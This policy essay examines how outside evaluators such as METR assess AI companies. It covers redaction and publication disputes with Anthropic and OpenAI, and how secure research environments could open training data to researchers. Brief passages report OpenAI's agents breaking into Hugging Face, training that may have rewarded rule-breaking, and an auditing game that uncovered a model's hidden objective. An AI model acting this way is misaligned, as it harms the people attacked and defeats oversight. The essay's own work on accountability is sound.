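The material METR could publish supports a wide range of estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, although it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

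A reader could therefore reasonably infer a speed-up of 10% or of nearly 200% from the published figures alone. METR had more evidence, but writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers are most useful when evidence is ambiguous, because they might favour a different interpretation. They also can't properly assess METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

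Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the OpenAI incident, had argued against this kind of report about six weeks earlier. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she accepted that outsiders must trust an evaluator not to lie, but argued that they shouldn't also have to trust its scientific judgement, because the science of judging whether people could lose control of AI is too immature. She wanted evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and more easily spot incompetent or overly friendly evaluators. The Anthropic assessment falls well short of this standard. Cotra thought the OpenAI report came fairly close to it, although METR had withheld its prompts and code.

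METR's access still produced findings that readers could not have obtained from Anthropic's publications. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

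In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though Anthropic could redact the review.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, reported that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

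Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all its relationships. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms as they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

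These replies partly confirm the story. A new evaluator may well need help to avoid mistakes, but Anthropic could offer corrections without having the power to withhold approval. Stan adds that Reuters saw a contract, apparently already in use at some laboratories, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Those terms are more generous than any in METR's three engagements, and they suggest that at least some companies can accept not having final approval over what evaluators publish.

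The companies also feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A supervised room in a TRE is a precedent for the first measure, but supervision by company employees would also reveal the evaluators' questions to the company.

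The ban's effect would depend on whether it applied to individuals or organisations. METR's last visit to OpenAI was on 15 and 16 August, a few days after it began work at Anthropic. A rule for individuals would have allowed both engagements as long as METR sent different people, but a rule for organisations would have stopped one of them and made the Frontier Risk Report impossible, since METR assessed four companies in the same month. With so few qualified evaluators, a rule for organisations would also leave each company with an assessor who couldn't compare it with the others.

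Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions.

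Before inviting METR in on this basis, Anthropic had named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was paying the firm and had said in the announcement that evaluation should not work this way. Anthropic's October criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture can probably afford to lose one client, so it may technically meet this rule, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy. As a new evaluator, Faculty would presumably also need Anthropic's approval for its reports.

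METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing them, but it does accept free use of the company's models. Without those credits and the high usage limits that OpenAI granted, it could hardly have analysed 1,300 long transcripts in the time available. The company can therefore slow an evaluator's work by withholding credits, although it can't enrich the evaluator by granting them.

### An output check and a redaction right

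A TRE's checkers protect the people and firms in the records, who have no part in the study. The host usually publishes its rules in advance, and a table that follows them should pass even if it embarrasses the host. An AI company's reviewer protects the company that the report is about. Under METR's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, the company could remove almost any non-public information. That right covers the company's secrets, but it also covers most of what an evaluator could discover about its conduct, because nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public.

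OpenAI's comments also went beyond confidentiality, and in response METR corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its report. Authors often benefit from such comments, and METR stands by its conclusions. But asking for a gentler tone is not part of a checker's job at a TRE.

These three engagements offer very little evidence that companies use redaction to hide embarrassing findings. OpenAI let METR publish a detailed account of its agents attacking another company, and Anthropic let METR publish the difference between its public and private estimates. Readers can't rule it out, because they can't see what the companies removed. METR's staff are best placed to notice, but METR has its own reasons to be selective about which redactions it disputes.

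The companies argue in their defence that their secrets and the evidence about risk are often the same facts. Someone with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. In the Anthropic assessment, for example, METR was investigating how the company had become faster at improving its models, which a competitor would also like to know. Anthropic adds that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors. It therefore prefers to show evaluators a great deal and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions, but not all the underlying information.

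Cotra's argument makes the overlap look even harder to avoid. She sees publishing evidence as useful partly because companies learn safety methods from each other's public documents, and legal and social obstacles make those methods hard to share privately. But rivals would also learn whatever else a detailed report contained. If a technique makes models both safer and cheaper to train, no edit to the report could share the safety benefit without also helping rivals cut their training costs.

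METR accepts restrictions because it would otherwise see much less. It explains in the Frontier Risk Report that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. During the OpenAI investigation, its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. These worries are sensible because companies can refuse METR access, but they also mean that companies can influence a report without redacting anything.

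METR can fairly argue from the results that the access was worthwhile. Mowshowitz, a prolific commentator on AI, observes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the material it saw inside Anthropic seems to have changed its mind. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to find out the rest.

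Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and it has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at those companies. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it grants. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, so embedded evaluators differ in this respect from the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, to whom Amodei had compared them.

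Gyges's point about authority is correct, and nothing in METR's contracts changes it. The point about staff is partly right, since 2.5 people for 11 weeks is a small team for a company whose main activity is research. Social ties could easily make an evaluator too sympathetic. But Gyges wrote in September, and in November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models might have crossed a warning threshold. METR therefore seems able to reach unwelcome conclusions, although it still can't force a company to let it prove them.

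### What a TRE-style output rule would change

A company and an evaluator could agree in writing, before the work begins, on what the company may remove from the evaluator's report. The protected list might include training methods, amounts of computing power, plans for unreleased models and ways to bypass safeguards. The list would not cover incidents, broken commitments or the evaluator's own estimates of risk. If an account of an incident revealed a training method, the company could remove the method but not the incident.

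The company would also need a specific, plausible reason for each redaction, as Ritchie advises for output checkers. Anthropic described its redactions only as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Under Ritchie's approach, its reviewer would have to explain what each passage would let a competitor do that it couldn't do already. Some of the analysis of bottlenecks would probably still be redacted, because knowing which obstacles matter could save a competitor a lot of effort.

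Often the evaluator could make a figure less precise, as TRE users do with small cells. Suppose a company ran 400 experiments a week last year and runs 1,000 now. The evaluator could publish only that the number had grown by a factor of 2.5. But a rival who already knew last year's figure could then calculate the current one. Differencing in a TRE poses the same problem, and the reviewer would likewise have to keep track of what is already public.

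OpenAI's limit of thirty passages is the closest any of these engagements came to such a rule. A limit on quantity makes it harder to copy a model's reasoning, and it applies equally to flattering and unflattering passages. METR could still report in its own words what it found in the other passages. If companies set such limits in advance, evaluators could choose the best passages to quote and plan the rest of the report around them.

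A log of redactions would improve on the summary statement. For each redaction, it would give the type of information removed, the company's reason and whether the evaluator agreed, so readers could tell a report that had lost thirty minor details from one that had lost its central argument. METR's table for Anthropic is already a partial log of this kind. Keeping a log needn't delay publication much. METR published ten days after its last visit to OpenAI and seven days after finishing at Anthropic, both quicker than the 20 working days the Honest Broker Service allows.

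The hardest feature of a TRE to reproduce is that it keeps the evidence available to other researchers. When a checker refuses to release a table, the records behind it stay in the environment, and another approved researcher can apply to repeat the analysis. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's team that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the work on Anthropic's acceleration.

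The UK House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day. He argued that a company with good reason not to publish something can still show it to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

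Every TRE depends on Byrne's distinction. Anthropic's reason applies to publication, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a few named people from reading the report under a duty of confidentiality. If Anthropic fears a leaked copy, it could let them read the report in a room and take nothing away. The UK Statistics Authority already does something similar when it meets data owners to show them the evidence behind an accreditation.

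Stricter limits on what a company can redact could also backfire. No contract requires a company to show an evaluator its training measurements or forecasts, so a company that expects to lose arguments about publication can share less. An evaluator should therefore negotiate access and publication together. The agreement should list the material she will see, set the rules for publishing it, and let her tell readers if the company later withholds anything on the list.

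## Access to training data, and who should run the environment

In 2026, outside evaluators mostly studied what AI models did. To learn why a model behaves as it does, researchers often need its training data too, which AI companies have seldom shown to anyone except in lawsuits. These data should be easier to open to researchers than the models, because they are stored records, and statistical offices have long let people study records they can't take away.

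### What researchers look for

Privacy researchers want to know which personal details a model has memorised. An outsider who gets a plausible phone number out of a chatbot can't tell whether it came from the training data or the model made it up. With access to that data, she could search for the number and count how often it appears. The count matters because models are more likely to memorise passages repeated many times in training, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022.

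People who test models want to know whether the test questions were in the training data. Suppose 200 of a test's 1,000 questions were. If the model gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, it scores 68%, which overstates how well it would do on new questions. A researcher who can search the training data can drop the 200 and report 60%, although she may miss questions that appear there in translation or in different words.

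Authors and publishers want to know which of their works a company copied. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a US bill that would let copyright owners use an administrative subpoena to find out. As of June 2026, the bill had only been introduced.

Others look for illegal or abusive material. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, describes audits of LAION-5B, a dataset that some developers have used for training. The auditors could inspect the dataset only because it was openly available, and they found racist content and child sexual abuse material in it.

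In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR asked for independent researchers to be able to run classifiers over the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The classifiers, which are AI models with written instructions about what to look for, would count how often similar incidents had occurred during training. If training had often rewarded a model for breaking rules, that might explain why it broke them later. METR also suggested ablation tests, in which a company removes some of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes.

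A classifier's count can be badly wrong when misconduct is rare. Suppose it reads 2 million training episodes and flags 12,000. Tests on episodes that people have labelled show that it catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. If n episodes really involved misconduct, then

0.9n + 0.005(2,000,000 − n) = 12,000,

which makes n about 2,200. The raw count is more than five times too high, so somebody needs to read a sample of the flagged episodes before anyone quotes it.

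A little evidence suggests that training data help auditors. Goyal and colleagues mention an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to the API did not. But the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show how much the data contributed.

### Why a TRE suits training data, and what differs

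An evaluator who tests a model has to hide her questions from the company. Someone who searches the data a model was trained on has less need to hide her searches, because the company can't change what the model has already learned from. The company could still withhold an embarrassing dataset. To make that harder, it could record a cryptographic fingerprint of every file when it trains a model. An inspector could then confirm that nobody had altered those files since, but she couldn't be sure that the company had recorded all of them.

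Most of the questions above also have short answers, such as a count, a rate, or a yes or no, so researchers could run queries on the data without reading any of it, as they do in OpenSAFELY. Ablation tests can't be done this way because they require the company to train another model.

The amount of data is a practical problem. In a November 2024 letter to a US court, written jointly with The New York Times and Daily News, OpenAI said it had made several hundred terabytes of text available for inspection. If each token (a word fragment that models process) takes up four bytes, 300 terabytes is 75 trillion tokens. If a cheap classifier costs 10 cents per million tokens, running it once over that much text would cost $7.5 million.

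A random sample is much cheaper. Classifying a million documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100 at the same price. If one document in 10,000 has the feature of interest, the researcher would find about 100 of them, give or take 20, which is enough to estimate a rate. But a sample will almost certainly miss one particular novel, so the host needs a searchable index of the whole collection to find it.

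De-identification gives little protection in free text like this, and most of the people in it, unlike UK Biobank's volunteers, never agreed to take part. The host therefore has to rely on a secure setting and on checking outputs.

Copyright gives the company a reason to refuse access that statistical offices don't have. A researcher who finds pirated books in the data has found evidence that could be used against the company hosting her. Harrington and Vermeulen think closed developers are unlikely to release training data because of copyright, and because illegal content in the data could make them liable under criminal and online safety laws. Moving the data to an outside host would also create another copy of works whose owners may already be suing the company over the first copy.

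A company's secrets are harder to remove from training data than names are from a medical dataset. A competitor would like to know which sources the company chose, how it filtered them and how much of each it used. Those choices show in the dataset's composition, so the company can't hide them by deleting a column, but it can limit what researchers take out.

### A query that returns only counts

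Suppose a researcher wants to know how much medical information about private individuals is in a company's web text. She writes instructions for a classifier that flags any page stating a named private person's illness, and tests them on public web pages. The host then runs the classifier on the training data and prepares this table (the figures are invented).

| Kind of website | Pages flagged | Different people named |
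|---|---|---|
| Patient forums | 48,000 | 9,100 |
| Local newspapers | 2,600 | 212 |
| School websites | 40 | 3 |

The 40 pages from school websites repeat the same few stories, so they meet a minimum count of ten only if the host counts pages rather than people. Because web text is often copied, even a high minimum could fail to protect anyone if it applied only to pages. The host should therefore apply the minimum to people and merge the schools into a larger category.

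The harm the small count could do depends on the source of the text. Anyone can already read a school's public website, so a snooper would mainly learn from the table where to look. If the text came from private emails that the company had licensed, the same count might be an outsider's first sign that the information existed.

Suppose the researcher asks for the local newspapers again, but without pages that mention a certain village, and the answer is 211 people. Both answers are far above the minimum, but differencing shows that exactly one person in the table comes from pages that mention the village. A neighbour could then search the newspaper's archive for the story.

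Rounding to the nearest ten would hide this, because both answers would become 210. But it wouldn't hide the difference between 215 and 214, which round to 220 and 210. A better defence is to fix the categories before the first run, refuse later filters that single out a person or a small place, and compare each request with the log. The host should also use one frozen version of the data throughout. Otherwise, if the company deletes a page at someone's request, running the same query before and after the deletion could expose that person.

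To protect the company, the host could report flagged pages per million for each kind of website. These rates would show the researcher where the problem is worst without revealing to competitors how much text the company took from newspapers. She would also want to know how accurate the classifier was, so the host could have a cleared reader check 500 flagged pages and release only the percentage that were flagged correctly.

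Litigants have already worked out something similar for chat logs. Under a protocol drawn up in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, OpenAI does its best to anonymise two samples of users' conversations, each with 5 million rows, and then runs keyword searches on them. Because OpenAI runs the searches, the other side has to trust the results. Any environment that an AI company runs by itself has the same weakness.

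### Inspection rooms in the copyright suits

In autumn 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors who were suing it look at its training data in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters. Futurism reports that OpenAI had never let an outside party see the data before. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge in California adopted the terms, which included a computer without internet or other network access.

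Days later the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved detailed rules for the newspapers' suit in its *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024). Anthropic and another group of authors agreed on similar rules and submitted them for approval in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025). The table compares the two sets of rules.

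| | OpenAI and the newspapers | Anthropic and the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A laptop connected only to the computer that holds the data | A computer with no internet access, with Python and common tools for analysing data |
| Hours | Business hours, with searches running overnight by arrangement | Business hours, with other times on reasonable request |
| Naming each new visitor | Five business days ahead | Three days ahead |
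| Extra software | Seven days' notice; OpenAI can't unreasonably refuse | Five days' notice; the two sides discuss any objection |
| Notes | No copied data and no encryption, but counts of matches, file sizes and match scores are allowed | No copied data, but visitors may list particular files and items |
| Extracts | "Reasonable and limited" portions, with an answer in seven business days | "Reasonable" portions, with an answer in five business days |

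Both sets of rules ban phones, cameras and drives from the room, and require visitors to show identification and sign a log. The company may watch only from outside the room, and only to prevent copying. OpenAI also has to provide a nearby room with internet access where nobody monitors the visitors. Anthropic's lawyers aren't supposed to read notes that visitors type on a computer borrowed from the company. These rules keep the visitors' questions private to some extent, although the searches still run on machines the company manages.

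A visitor who wants an extract saves it in a special folder and marks where it came from. The company must then hand it over or object that the request is excessive, unjustified or for a purpose the rules don't permit. If the two sides can't agree, a judge decides. An AI company can't withhold an extract just because it is embarrassing, and a visitor who suspects this can appeal to somebody independent. METR had nobody independent to appeal to in its engagements with AI companies.

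The courts also restrict who may see the material. The New York court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) limits access mainly to each side's outside lawyers, experts who have signed an undertaking, and up to five in-house lawyers. The in-house lawyers can't have roles that would let them use the material for competitive or editorial decisions. Only outside lawyers may see contracts with third parties, unless the producing company and the third party both agree. An AI company could apply the test for in-house lawyers to researchers, by asking whether a researcher's job would let her exploit what she learns.

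### What went wrong, and what left the room

The newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the inspection by 1 November 2024 and were far from finished. They complained in the joint letter of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week and of software that OpenAI had refused, delayed or installed badly. OpenAI replied that the newspapers' consultants had overwhelmed the file system with badly formed searches, and that the trouble stopped once the consultants managed the machine's resources better. It also said they had asked for hundreds of irrelevant tools, including software for maps and audio.

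These claims come from opponents in a lawsuit, but both sides agreed that the searches had produced millions of matches. They disagreed about who should run the searches. The newspapers wanted OpenAI to identify which of their works it had used, because only OpenAI held the information. OpenAI said it couldn't easily do this for nearly 20 million works. It offered to run some of the better-defined searches, but said the newspapers hadn't supplied the details it needed.

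Two weeks later, OpenAI engineers accidentally erased all the search data on one of the two virtual machines the newspapers were using. eDiscovery Today (2024) reports that the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. A host that holds the only copy of a researcher's work can accidentally destroy it, so an independent party should keep a backup.

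Litigants have also argued about which datasets are in scope. Google, sued by artists and writers, refused to make further datasets available because it said the case covered only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit* reports that the plaintiffs had learned of those datasets only from a deposition the month before. A researcher cannot question employees under oath, so she might never find out that a dataset existed.

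Sometimes the data did leave the developer's systems. In January 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). OpenAI had offered only documents of at least 20,000 words, and warned that a full copy would be stored on a less secure system. The judge let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical details secret and told both sides to write a new security plan. In a case against Meta, by contrast, the judge ordered the company to produce more datasets but thought handing over the raw data would be too burdensome.

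Anthropic had to produce text and metadata from two collections of pirated books by September 2025, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music tries to use Bartz book author tactic to get discovery* (2025) describes. In March 2026, a judge told OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs of its models' outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Both transfers create the same problem as UK Biobank's downloads.

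These cases show that an AI company can admit people who are trying to prove it broke the law and still keep most of the data in the room, but they don't show that the same rooms would work for research. Notes about the data stay confidential, so a scholar couldn't publish from them without further permission. The visitors also had the money for 27 person-days of work in the first few weeks, and they could take complaints to a judge.

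### Four kinds of host

Researchers have no judge to turn to, so what they can do depends largely on who runs the environment. The table compares four possible operators. Where nobody has yet tried an arrangement with training data, the comparison draws on experience with social media data and government testing.

| Host | Who can refuse access | Who checks outputs | Who pays | What power the host has |
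|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, by choice | The company | The company, within limits it has agreed to | Mostly the company, sometimes with charities | It chooses the data and can end the scheme |
| Company, under a legal duty | A regulator; the company can ask for changes on narrow grounds | Whoever the access conditions name | The company supplies the data; researchers fund their own work | It still prepares the data and can cause delay |
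| Public body | The body, and also the company if taking part is voluntary | The body, often after consulting the company | Taxpayers | It decides what the public learns |
| Independent intermediary | The intermediary, for data it already has | The intermediary | Grants, fees or gifts from companies | It can treat applicants fairly but depends on others for data |

### Companies that open their data by choice

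Facebook has the longest record of this. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of its users' data, the political scientists Gary King and Nathaniel Persily founded Social Science One to give academics access to the company's records. Academics reviewed the proposals, charitable foundations paid for the research and Facebook prepared the data. Facebook didn't release the main dataset, on about 38 million web links people had shared, until February 2020, after the funders had threatened to withdraw.

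In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the data Facebook had given researchers with a report the company had published and found that the figures didn't match. Facebook then admitted that it had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it couldn't infer. Researchers had been using the data for a year and a half. Better statistics wouldn't have revealed the omission, because nothing in the files showed who was missing. Giglietto found the error only because he had another source to compare.

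Facebook's parent company, Meta, gave academics more authority in its studies of the 2020 US election. Meta paid the project's costs, but the outside researchers took no money from it. They had the final say over the papers, and Meta couldn't block a result it disliked. But Meta's staff handled the raw data.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, judged the studies rigorous but didn't think others should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission" in the title of his 2023 essay in *Science*. The academics could ask only about data they knew existed, and they relied on Meta's staff to tell them what existed. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that Meta had made emergency changes to its news feed during the study, so one experiment compared its alternative feed with an unusually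 clean version of the normal one.

A company that hosted its own training data would have the same advantages. It could publish every result without interference and still mislead people by leaving out a dataset. It would also choose the researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen found that AI companies' existing access schemes let the companies favour research that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. They cite an earlier paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues that reported a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants get access.

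### Companies under a legal duty

The EU's Digital Services Act removes much of that choice. Under Article 40, researchers can ask for non-public data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study the risks these services pose to society. They apply to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its European base. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that a rule like this may exclude groups that campaign as well as do research.

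If the regulator approves a request, the platform can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. When it does, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. The platform has no right to approve the findings.

The procedure for non-public data took three years to set up and opened on 29 October 2025. The European Commission's early enforcement concerned a separate right to study public posts. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to such data too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. The decision came two years after the Commission opened the case, which is a long time for a doctoral student to wait. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's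 worldwide annual turnover, so a company that keeps refusing access can eventually face a large penalty.

Harrington and Vermeulen argue that Article 40 may cover AI models that very large platforms build into their services. They mention that two research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, asked Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant. Access to training data would be harder to get, because almost any request would involve trade secrets. The regulator would probably have to insist on an inspection room or count-only queries to prevent the trade-secret exception from blocking most requests.

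The main US proposal concentrates on audits. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would impose duties that vary with developer size and set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. It would also allow emergency orders against a dangerous model. Penalties would be up to $10 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill would stop states from imposing their own new obligations on catastrophic risk, which might rule out state schemes for research access in that area.

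LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and that the House referred it to two committees. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee session on the bill in September and new wording on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. LegiScan's September record showed no action after the referral. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

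Compulsory audits would get outsiders into companies that now refuse them, but an auditor normally checks whether a company meets a set standard. A researcher with her own question, such as how many private medical histories a model was trained on, would get more from a law like Article 40.

### Public bodies

A government testing centre could run an environment for training data much as a statistical office does for census records. It already employs people who understand the models, and it has no product to sell. But it often depends on the companies' goodwill. Harrington and Vermeulen wrote in 2024 that the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had been unable to access models before release, despite the companies' voluntary commitments.

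A centre also needs to be independent of the government. The UK Statistics Authority reports to Parliament and not to ministers, which makes it harder for a minister to stop an awkward study. The US centre for testing AI, CAISSI, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. But in November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Researchers and companies therefore can't be sure who sees the centre's work or influences it, though this doesn't prove that anyone has changed a result.

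The US government has also refused to release key documents about its voluntary framework for testing AI, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did so despite reaching an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. When a data holder publishes its approval rules and a register of projects, outsiders can notice unfair refusals. If a government keeps even the framework secret, they can't tell whether it treats companies or researchers equally.

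These objections are to how particular governments run their centres, and a law could address some of them by giving the director a fixed term and requiring a public register. But governments buy AI systems and want their own countries' companies to succeed, so they will often have a stake in what the findings are.

### Independent intermediaries

Universities already hold some platform data. The Social Media Archive at the University of Michigan, started partly with a gift from Meta, holds data from the 2020 election studies. The archive, not Meta, vets applicants who want to use the data. A critic of the studies can therefore repeat the analysis without asking Meta, which is not possible with METR's work at Anthropic.

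However, the archive can share only what it receives. It has also handled applications for the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts, but Meta decides what the library contains. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, an older monitoring tool that many researchers and journalists relied on, and no archive could have prevented this.

Harrington and Vermeulen propose an independent body to select and vet researchers for AI companies. It could also provide subsidised access and authorise the use of models, data and internal documents through a secure system. They suggest placing it in an existing public body or an industry-funded organisation. They also suggest giving some researchers continuing access so that they can monitor a company over time. They cite a proposal from Longpre and colleagues to let several organisations vouch for their own networks of researchers,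 so an applicant turned down by one could try another.

Earlier, Percy Liang and colleagues suggested a review board that would assess proposals and make recommendations that the developer could ignore. The public would see which projects a company had refused against expert advice, but the board couldn't guarantee anyone access. Harrington and Vermeulen would also start with voluntary arrangements, but they concede that a legal mandate may be necessary because companies had been reluctant to work even with the UK government's institute.

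### Dividing the host's powers

The host doesn't have to hold all these powers. For training data, it is probably best to leave the data on the company's machines and let someone else make most of the decisions. Copying hundreds of terabytes to a university would be expensive, would create another place from which the company's secrets could be stolen, and might provoke new copyright claims. OpenSAFELY already divides the roles this way between the companies that hold GP records and NHS England.

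An independent body would approve the projects, send the researchers' code to the data and check the outputs. The company could object to a particular output on grounds listed in advance, as it can in the inspection rooms, and an arbitrator would settle the dispute within a fixed time. A regulator would need the power to make the company take part. The companies could fund the body through a levy, so that it didn't depend on gifts from any one of them. The EU already charges the largest platforms an annual fee for their supervision.

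The company would still know more than anyone else about what it had left out. The independent body could look for gaps by searching for documents it had good reason to expect, such as passages the model can reproduce word for word, and by comparing the results with other sources, as Giglietto did. It should also be able to interview the engineers who assembled the data. The artists suing Google learned about the missing datasets by questioning a witness, and could not have discovered them by searching the files they already had.
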